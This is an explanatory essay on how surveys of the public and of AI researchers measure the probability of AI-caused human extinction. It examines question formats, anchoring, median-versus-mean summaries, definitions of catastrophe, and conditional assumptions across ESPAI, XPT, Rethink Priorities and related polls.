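Even when a survey asks for a probability, researchers must choose how to summarise the answers. On 2–3 June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults from an opt-in panel how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and weighted the answers to match the population. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, while 13% of people said there was no chance at all. Any of the first three figures could be reported as "the public's estimate",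 but Rethink Priorities advised showing the whole spread of answers.

A minority of very high answers pulled the mean well above the median, as also happened with ESPAI's 9% and 5%.

When respondents divide 100% among several outcomes, the medians also may not add up to 100%, although the means do. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of AI researchers with the same five outcomes, in which the medians from best to worst were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, a total of 75%. The missing 25 points don't belong to any outcome, so a pie chart of the medians would be wrong.

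The worst mistake is to turn a median probability into a share of people. The news site Decrypt did this in January 2024, when it treated ESPAI's 5% as the proportion of researchers who expected AI to wipe out humanity. The 5% was the chance that the median researcher gave to extremely bad outcomes. If 5% of researchers had been certain of extinction and the rest had ruled it out, the median would have been zero. Decrypt's version makes concern look like the view of a small fringe, but 58% of respondents put the chance at 5% or higher.

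### Agreeing with a statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of people. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

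A sentence written for that purpose has to suit people who disagree about the odds. Ruth could sign it with an estimate of 8%, and so could someone whose estimate was 0.5% or 60%. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it too, and days later wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison, agreed that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and was surprised by the headlines about extinction.

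Rethink Priorities asked the public about the same statement in its June poll, and 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Half of the public put the chance of extinction below about 15%, so at least 9% must have both agreed with the statement and given a figure that low, and probably many more did. Agreement did not imply much worry either, since 68% said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life.

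Disagreement is just as hard to convert into a probability. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey that asked new respondents to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Only 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Some people who objected to the comparison with nuclear war may have thought extinction more likely than Schneier did.

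Agreement with the statement is therefore a reasonable measure of how many people want the world to make AI risk a priority, if we account for people's tendency to agree with almost anything. It shouldn't appear among estimates of how likely extinction is.

### Ratings and words

Rating scales have more steps than yes or no, but a rating of concern is not a probability, either in ESPAI or in Quinnipiac's poll. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether respondents rated a scenario highly because they thought it especially likely, especially disastrous or both.

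In April 2023, Rethink Priorities tried to avoid this problem by asking about worry and likelihood in separate questions. Only 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within ten years, and 22% within fifty. But these questions expressed probability in words, and people interpret such words very differently.

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 149 British adults to describe the odds of winning a lottery using five phrases, then to turn each phrase into a percentage. Answers for "likely" ranged from 25% to 100% and averaged 69%, while answers for "unlikely" ranged from 0% to 80% and averaged 27%. Only a few people gave the extreme answers, and most answers for "likely" were within about 11 points of the average. Even so, two people with the same belief could honestly give different answers when asked whether extinction is "likely".

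What people mean by "likely" may also vary with the event. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described an avalanche, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting one off is high for a skier. People might also call a 10% chance of extinction "likely", though none of these studies tested that. Translation makes international surveys harder still. In Rakotondravony and colleagues' experiment, people drew a chance about 20 points lower for the French version of "likely" than for the English, and 26 points lower for the German. Most of the gap probably comes from the translators' choice of *possible* and *möglich*, which are closer in meaning to the English "possible".

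Reducing a probability to a yes or no loses the most information when the probability is low. According to Rethink Priorities, 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in its April poll, but only 13% said zero when asked for a percentage in June. The June question covered a longer period, up to 2100, which may explain some of the difference. Many people probably also use "not at all likely" for a chance of 1% or 2%.

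On some ESPAI questions, AI Impacts prints a range next to each phrase, such as "even chance (41–60%)". The ranges make clear what the phrases mean, but "very unlikely (<10%)" would still be a poor answer option for extinction because it would group Ruth's 8% with one in a million.

### The case for simple questions

Simple questions are quick to answer, so a pollster can fit several into a short interview or add one to a survey on another subject. People with little interest in AI can also answer them. When a question asks for a percentage, Rethink Priorities warned, respondents may not understand what their answer implies.

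People may not find probabilities difficult. US Census Bureau interviewers who had tried both kinds of survey told Juster almost unanimously that respondents had less trouble giving the chances that they would buy something than saying whether they intended to. Manski noted in 1989 that survey researchers rarely asked for probabilities because they thought people could not answer sensibly, and he doubted that they had any evidence for this. The interviewers' experience may not apply to questions about AI risk, because people know a good deal about whether they will buy a car but have no experience of human extinction.

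Pollsters can also repeat a simple question for years, as Pew has done with its question on excitement and concern. AI Impacts has produced a trend from a long question too, but only among researchers, whom it pays to take part. A trend from a simple question can miss changes that don't cross the threshold between answers. If everyone's estimate of extinction risk rose from 1% to 8%, the share calling it "likely" might not move.

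The strongest argument for simple questions is that asking whether AI will do more good than harm may tell legislators more about what the public wants than a probability would. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that policymakers in democracies respond to public support and demand. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, people who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose a federal agency to regulate it. Those who thought extinction more likely tended to support the agency, but that link was weaker and might have been chance. They were, however, more likely to support a pause in some AI research. The poll measured belief in extinction in words, not percentages, so it doesn't show that a percentage would have predicted these views less well.

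*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of survey answers to estimate support for legal requirements on AI. Estimated support was 93.4% among people who thought current rules were not strict enough and 72.9% among those who thought they were too strict. The difference is unsurprising, since both questions are about regulation, but the second figure is useful to legislators because it shows that most people who found the existing rules too strict still supported legal requirements.

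A vote on a bill is a yes or no, so a legislator who wants to know whether Ruth would support a bill should ask her that, not how likely she thinks extinction is.

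## Do percentages and odds give the same answer?

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction both as a percentage and as "1 in X" odds, the typical answer in one format was more than half a million times the typical answer in the other. The format should not matter, because a 5% chance and a 1 in 20 chance are the same. (Strictly, "1 in 20" is a probability and the matching odds are 19 to 1 against, but most people call both odds.)

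### The same people, two answers

The institute ran this public survey alongside the XPT to compare ordinary people with the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Williams describes the 912 respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered some of the tournament's questions. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says the team recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

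When the institute first asked the public for percentages, the median answer was 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was between those of the superforecasters (0.38%) and the experts (3%). The institute then asked the same group a different question, described in the tournament report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The question first listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

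| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two answers on AI imply very different risks. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. The 2% answer implies that a person is 6,000 times as likely to die in an AI extinction as from lightning, while the other implies that death from lightning is 100 times as likely as death in an AI extinction.

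The format had much less effect on how the two risks compared. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that respondents were fairly consistent about how AI ranks among the dangers, even though they had very little idea how probable any of them is.

The medians also don't show how many people changed their answers. Suppose five people put the chance at 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. In the second format, the first three give 1 in 30 million or less, and the other two stick to 10% and 50%. The median falls from 2% to 1 in 30 million, while the mean only falls from 12.6% to 12%. In the real survey, too, the more worried half of the sample may have hardly changed their answers.

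An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in the comments under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament, but not much about this one, and that its size surprised everybody.

### What could have caused the drop

The follow-up differed from the original question in at least three ways that could matter. It used a different format, included a list of examples, and freed people from the habit of answering in whole numbers between 0 and 100.

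Some evidence suggests that the format matters by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk less alarming as a percentage than as a frequency, so "5%" sounds safer than "1 in 20 people". Someone trying to convey a given level of alarm would then need a higher number when answering in percentages, which fits the direction of the institute's result. But this can hardly explain the size of the result, because in weather-forecast experiments reviewed in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), the choice between frequencies and probabilities made only a small difference. Whether the probability matched the decision mattered much more. People deciding whether to warn of winds above 20 knots made few errors when they knew the chance of winds above 20 knots, and far more when they knew the chance of winds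 below it. All of this research is about how people read probabilities, though, while survey respondents have to produce them.

The effect of preferring whole numbers is easier to see. A person who believes in a 1 in 30 million chance has to write 0.0000033% in a percentage box, which few people would think to do. If they stick to whole numbers, they must choose between 0%, which sounds like a claim that extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is 300,000 times too high. In a "1 in X" box, typing one more zero makes the risk ten times smaller. But this format works badly for high probabilities, because no whole number X gives a probability between 50% and 100%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 70% must choose between 1 in 2 and certainty, or type 1 in 1.43.

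The examples may have acted as anchors. Anchoring means that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The best-known demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The institute's respondents had just read examples about lightning and a newborn becoming president, which are poor guides to the risk from AI but bring very small numbers to mind.

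Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about another follow-up that supports this explanation. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Karger said these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second reading is right, they mean "as unlikely as anything you have mentioned", and the exact number depends on which events are on the list.

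Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much such cues can change an answer. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes a test that randomly varied the reference values forecasters saw and the range of the slider they answered on. The forecasts were generally robust to these changes, although they were higher with wider sliders. Those forecasters were predicting the results of studies in development economics, where the plausible answers do not span six or seven orders of magnitude. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examined a case closer to this one, in which people judge an outcome less likely after seeing the small probability of each separate path to it. Much of the effect came from a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers. A small subset could have moved the institute's median so far only if almost half of the sample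 had already said 0%.

Asking twice may also have had an effect. If a researcher repeats the question and adds a list of rare events, a respondent may reasonably conclude that their first answer was too high.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to assign people at random and ask each of them only once. Three answer formats would be enough: a plain percentage box, a percentage box with a note that decimals such as 0.001% are welcome, and "1 in X". Within each format, a third of the people would see no examples, a third only common events such as coin flips and dice, and a third rare events as well. The examples would have to use the same format as the answer, so people giving percentages would read that the lifetime risk of dying from lightning is 0.00033%. If the "1 in X" answers were still tiny without any examples, the format would be responsible. The examples would be responsible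 if percentages fell sharply when people saw rare events. A sample of 912 would give about 100 people in each of the nine groups, which should be plenty for an effect anywhere near this size.

Even that experiment would not show which format produces the most accurate answers. To test this, Karger proposes asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in September 2024. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats did better than others, but Karger did not yet know whether that would hold up. The best format for questions about fridges also may not be the best for questions about extinction, because people can picture a falling fridge and have some sense of how rarely they hear of one.

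### Does the same problem affect AI researchers?

If experts respond to the format as the public did, they may believe the risk is much lower than ESPAI's median of 5%. Even a modest effect would matter, because an eightfold drop would lower the XPT experts' 3% to the superforecasters' level. In October 2025, Katja Grace addressed this concern in AI Impacts' FAQ on its survey methods and concluded that it was unlikely to be a big issue for ESPAI.

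Grace argues that a researcher who believes in a 0.0001% chance, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. This is convincing if people start with a number and round it. But many probably start with a feeling that extinction is very unlikely and look for a number that sounds right, and on a scale up to 100, 5 sounds low. Karger gives an example of how high such a number can go. On a *New York Times* podcast, an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan professed optimism and, when asked whether that meant zero, put the chance at about 15%. Khan may have meant exactly that, and considered it optimistic compared with the estimates of other people in technology.

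Grace also points out that many researchers gave answers far above 5%. It would be odd if people who answered 5% really believed less than 1% while people who answered 50% believed 50%. It would also be odd if many researchers' true beliefs were above 10% and hardly any were around 5%, though less so if researchers are split between those who take the danger seriously and those who dismiss it. Because of the high answers, the mean would also hold up much better than the median if the low answers were overstated. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes. If everybody else had really meant zero, the mean would still be at least 3.8%, but the median would be zero.

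Fewer mistakes than that would bring down the median. About 42% of respondents answered below 5%, and Grace accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. If everyone who answered below 5% meant almost zero, the median would fall to almost zero once another 8% of the sample meant the same. That 8% is about two in five of the people who answered between 5% and 10%. ESPAI also asked separately about extinction, and on one of the three wordings slightly more than half of respondents gave 10% or more. The median for that wording would still be at least 10% even if every lower answer meant zero.

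Grace also points out that researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. If a few comparisons with rare events could cut an estimate by a factor of 600,000, people who had thought about the subject for years should have come across some and lowered theirs. This is the best available evidence about researchers themselves, but people choose how much to think about AI. Those who find extinction plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it, which would raise this group's average even if thinking lowered everyone's estimate. They may also have spent those years in conversations where everyone uses percentages.

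Finally, Grace notes that, to her knowledge, the effect had been seen only once. That still appears true for questions about extinction. The version with a shorter list of examples came from the same team and the same pool of respondents, so it isn't an independent replication. In 2024 Karger said the institute had not tried the method on superforecasters or experts. The institute's employee expected it to affect them less than the public, because the experts mostly had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, but an effect much smaller than the public's 600,000-fold difference could still be large.

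Grace is right that a lower answer is not automatically better. Some respondents picked the rarest event on the list, whatever it was, which is a reason to doubt the 1 in 30 million figure. Most of the researchers who wrote 5% probably would not have settled on one in a million with more help. It is much less clear whether they would have settled on 5% or 0.5%, and nobody has run the experiment.

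### Answers that drift towards the middle

People tend to give percentages that are too high for rare things, even when the question isn't about the end of the world. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) objects to a widely shared YouGov result that Americans think one in five people are transgender, when the real share is around 1%. The post claims that nobody believes the 20% figure, and it does seem unlikely that many people expect to find four transgender people in a random group of twenty. They probably know that transgender people are a small minority, but not how small, and give a number that sounds low.

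Part of the problem is that someone who believes in a 1% chance and is unsure how to express it can err downwards by at most one point, but upwards by ten or twenty. These errors do not cancel out when averaged over many people. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect, which makes low probabilities too high and high ones too low. The effect distorts the mean more than the median.

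An answer of 50% can mislead for a different reason. Surveys that ask for probabilities often collect suspiciously many 50s. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued that many people who give this answer are using "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech for having no idea, and do not mean that the event is as likely as not.

A few such answers can make a group look much more worried than it is. If 90 people give an average of 5% for extinction and another 10 write 50% because they don't know, the mean is 9.5%, almost double what it would be without those ten, though the median may barely change. ESPAI's question with five outcomes avoids the 50% answers but could have a similar problem. A respondent with no idea might divide the 100% evenly, and so appear to see a 20% chance of something extremely bad, such as human extinction. A "don't know" option would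 let these people say that they don't know.

### A blank box and a list of options

In 2021, two surveys asked people working on AI safety for the probability of an AI disaster and got rather different answers. One, run in May by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, let people type any number. The other offered 33 options, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen of them were below 10% and only two were above 90%.

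| | Blank box | List of options |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 44, from about 117 people | 75 |
| Outcome | A drastically less valuable future, because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | An existential catastrophe due to AI |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |

The blank-box survey also asked about the risk from doing too little technical safety research, and the median there was 20%.

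The list could well have lowered the answers, since people take the options in a survey as a hint about what is normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1985) showed this in *Response Scales* by asking Germans how much television they watched a day. Only 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours when most of the options were below that, compared with about 38% when most were above it. The safety researchers saw fourteen options for a risk under 10%, with the lowest first. On some screens they had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%.

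A list of options could shift even the estimates of people who study a risk for a living, because many of those who replied said their numbers were unstable or might change after more thought. They should still be harder to influence than people trying to remember their viewing habits, and some of their answers in the blank box were as exact as 1.9% or 68%.

The two questions also described different outcomes. The one with the list covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, while the one with the blank box covered only AI systems failing to do what their users want. By these definitions, the list should have produced higher numbers. But the blank-box question's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" sounds milder than "existential catastrophe", which some respondents may have taken to mean only extinction. This wording could have contributed to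 the higher numbers in the blank box.

The two surveys also had different respondents. The blank-box survey went to staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the other left out both companies but reached several smaller organisations. MIRI's staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in the blank-box survey, and 1 of 43 in the other. Their median was 70%, but they don't seem to account for much of the gap. Among the 22 people in the blank-box survey who named another employer, the median was still 26%, more than twice the figure from the list. The remaining gap could come from the options, the wording, other differences between the two groups, or chance, since 22 people is a very small sample.

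## Which outcome are people being asked about?

People who give a probability of "doom" from AI may not mean the same thing by it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article lists estimates from 10% to 99.99%, and for most of them readers cannot tell which meaning the person intended. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes p(doom), the usual shorthand for such estimates, as the risk of human extinction in its main text and, more broadly, as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" in a footnote.

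Survey researchers are clearer because they publish their wording, but they have not agreed on one outcome either.

### What each definition covers

Even questions about extinction cover different outcomes. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. ESPAI's questions on extinction cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so they include futures in which people live on but never regain control.

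"Existential catastrophe" is broader still. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This would include a world ruled for ever by a dictator with AI police, but it might not include human extinction if the machines that replaced us built a flourishing civilisation of their own.

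Other researchers define the outcome by the number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard on which four AI models forecast catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and has a separate forecast for human disempowerment.

| Outcome in the question | Everyone dies | People survive but lose control for good | AI kills 15% of people and the rest recover |
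|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Included | Included | Not included |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Included | Probably included | Probably not included |
| Existential catastrophe | Almost always included | Included | Not included |
| Death of at least 10% of people | Included | Not included | Included |

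An outcome that includes another must be at least as probable as the one it includes. An estimate for extinction is therefore a minimum for both "extinction or disempowerment" and "the death of at least a tenth of humanity". Either of these two broader outcomes could be the more probable one, because each includes cases that the other leaves out.

Suppose that Ruth, who puts extinction at 8%, sees a further 3% chance that people permanently lose control but live comfortably, and a further 6% chance that AI causes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity before the rest recover. She should answer 8% to a question about extinction, 11% to one about extinction or disempowerment, and 14% to one about the death of at least a tenth of humanity. She might put only 8% on "extremely bad" outcomes, because she thinks a comfortable life under AI rule would be bad but not extremely bad. ESPAI's five-outcome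 question is about the long run, so the disaster might not count as bad there at all, since a world that recovers could end up flourishing.

The difference is large in real forecasts too. The XPT's experts gave a median of 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 3% for AI causing extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were about 2.1% and 0.38%. Quoting the catastrophe figure instead of the extinction figure makes each group look four to six times as worried.

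"Extremely bad" is the vaguest of these outcomes because respondents decide for themselves what it includes. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar five-outcome question to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their worst option was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", which respondents gave an average probability of 18% overall and 8% among the most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts' version instead gives human extinction as an example. Nobody has tested whether the words in brackets affect people's answers, and comparing the surveys' averages can't settle it because their respondents differ too much.

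Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, wrote that the levels of badness in this question seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she had added questions about extinction. But the new questions also covered disempowerment, which created another ambiguity. Writing for AI Impacts in 2025, she explained that she was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, and accepted that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She thought literal extinction might be a small part, since some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

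Grace also warned that "risk of extinction", a common summary of these results, can be misleading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a 14.4% mean "extinction risk" from the version of the question with a 100-year limit, but warns that definitions of doom vary. The shorthand goes back to the survey's own report, in which Grace and colleagues put the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

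### When a part seems likelier than the whole

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question. It asked some for the probability of "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and others for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.

| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
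| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |

Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could end humanity. Terrorists could use an obedient AI to design a virus, for example, or governments could fight a war with AI weapons. The second probability therefore cannot be higher than the first, but in both years the answers for the second were higher.

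Grace called the 2022 result weird and suggested it might be chance, since different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%. Because many people answer in round numbers, a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 51.4% of the 661 people asked about loss of control answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

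That makes the doubled median weak evidence, but the means don't have this problem. Given how widely the answers varied in 2023, chance would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than 1% of the time. The gap in 2022 was larger, at 4.8 points, but with so few respondents it could more easily be chance. Since the 2023 survey repeated the result with many more people, the effect is probably real, though modest.

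A likely explanation comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), who argued in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, which they called its support. If *s*(A) is the support for one possibility and *s*(B) the support for the alternative, then the judged probability of A is

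*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Suppose the possibility that "future AI advances" end humanity has a support of 1, and humanity's survival has a support of 19. The judged probability that humanity ends is then 1/20, or 5%. If mentioning loss of control brings a specific story to mind and raises the first number to 2, the judged probability rises to 2/21, or almost 10%, even though the question now covers fewer ways for humanity to end.

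Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. The theory also allows a single part to get a higher estimate than the whole, as loss of control did in ESPAI, although no single cause of death did so here. It requires only that the parts together get at least as much support as the whole.

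An earlier experiment is closer to the ESPAI result. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake.

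Some ESPAI respondents may also have misread the question about control. If they took it to ask how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI, they could give a higher number than for AI advances in general without contradicting themselves. This misreading and the effect described by support theory could both have contributed, and the results don't separate them.

Support theory also predicts that people will think an outcome less likely when a question spells out the alternatives. The five-outcome question spells out four alternatives to "extremely bad". Its 2023 mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment due to AI advances, even though "extremely bad" ought to cover about as much or more. Having to make five numbers add up to 100% may also have lowered the answers for "extremely bad".

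Grace and colleagues point out that the two types of question have similar medians, and suggest that most people who gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes were thinking of extinction or something similar. They may be right, but the means are not close, and the medians could also be similar because two effects cancel out. Asking about a narrower outcome should lower the answers, while naming extinction and disempowerment directly may raise them.

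We cannot tell from logic alone which of two inconsistent answers to correct. Researchers asked about AI in general may have forgotten about loss of control and answered too low, or those asked about loss of control may have been swayed by a vivid scenario and answered too high. Either way, the gap between the two answers is small compared with the disagreement among researchers, many of whom are tens of percentage points apart on the same question.

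### If AI is built, and if nobody intervenes

A probability also depends on what respondents must assume. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds HLMI by 2100, and that HLMI would have a 20% chance of causing extinction by then if somebody did. If AI has no other route to extinction, the overall probability is

(50% × 20%) + (50% × 0%) = 10%.

This person should answer 20% to a question that assumes HLMI by 2100 and 10% to one that doesn't. If they also see a 2% chance that weaker AI causes extinction in a world without HLMI, the second answer rises to 11%.

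Two people can also agree on the overall figure for different reasons. One may be certain that HLMI is coming and think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Another may be certain that HLMI would kill everyone but think there is only a 10% chance that anyone builds it. Both answer 10% overall, but if someone built HLMI, the first would still put the chance of extinction at 10%, while the second would put it at 100%.

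Unlike its extinction questions, ESPAI's five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist at some point. The assumption probably makes little difference for researchers who expect HLMI eventually, since it sets no date. It matters a lot for anyone who thinks HLMI is impossible, because they have to describe the effects of something they don't expect to happen.

Assumptions about policy can matter more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. They asked the ESPAI question on AI advances but told people to assume that "companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Ruth expects a 20% chance of extinction without strict rules and 2% with them. If the question had been about extinction alone, she would have answered 20% with this assumption and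 8% without it.

Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was about 50%. Afterwards, the median was in the 60–80% range and the mean was 57%. The median in ESPAI had been 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their added assumption may have raised the answers, and they list other differences from ESPAI, including the answer options and who chose to attend.

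The assumption is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A person's overall probability must be at least the chance that companies proceed unimpeded multiplied by the risk if they do. Someone who puts the risk at 5% overall and 50% without intervention must therefore think companies have at most a 10% chance of proceeding unimpeded, and few people would have thought that in March 2026. The gap is probably due more to the audience, who had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

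Researchers can avoid the confusion by asking for the overall probability, the chance of the condition, and the probability if the condition holds. AIRO, whose forecasts come from AI models rather than people, does something similar for AI capabilities. In September 2026, its median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. The Forecasting Research Institute then told each model to assume faster progress over the next six months, at a level that its own forecast gave a one in four chance of being exceeded. The forecasts rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Together, the forecasts show both the estimated risk and how much it depends on progress.

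### What comes to mind first

Some surveys don't specify an outcome. The University College London team asked researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. RAI UK published the results as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, malicious use in 10.6%, misuse in 9.9% and misinformation in 8.8%.

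The 3.4% excludes some answers that fit ESPAI's outcome. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, so the three topics could together make up as much as 8.4% of answers. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged that it involved subjective judgement.

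Even the larger figure is weak evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. If Ruth were in the survey and thought AI was almost certain to flood the internet with false information, she might answer "misinformation" and still put extinction at 8%. If every researcher shared her views, the London team would find nobody naming existential risk, and AI Impacts would find a median of 8% for extremely bad outcomes. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% may still name it because nothing else would be as bad.

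Researchers also had little reason to mention more than one worry. The shares for all topics add up to about 137%, so most answers probably covered only one or two topics. A researcher may have left out extinction only because another worry came first.

ESPAI found both patterns in one survey. Its respondents were most concerned about false information, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5% or 10%. The London result is what one would expect from people with these views, so it does not contradict those numbers.

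The open question suits the purpose of O'Donovan and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices, and by extreme promises and threats, represented what AI researchers think. The answers are good evidence that most of the researchers who replied don't see existential risk as their main worry. The paper's title goes further than this evidence, because researchers can be concerned about existential risk even if it isn't their main worry.

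*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, dates the survey to summer 2024 and reports that 4,260 responses were analysed. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. That comparison comes from Grace, who runs the rival ESPAI survey, but a low response rate is a weakness in any survey. The main difficulty here is that the answers are not probabilities, which would be true even if everyone had replied.

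Giving people a list of answers can change how many of them mention AI. From 31 July to 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or similar weapons and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov showed people in Britain a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% chose AI or robots.

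AI's rise from 9% to 17% probably understates the prompt's effect. Most people in the first survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two each, which should have lowered the share for every cause. The share for climate change did fall, to 38%. AI rose from roughly 3% to more than 8% of all the causes people gave.

Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it and worry that writing it down would look silly. In the second case, the open question misses people who already believe that AI could cause extinction.

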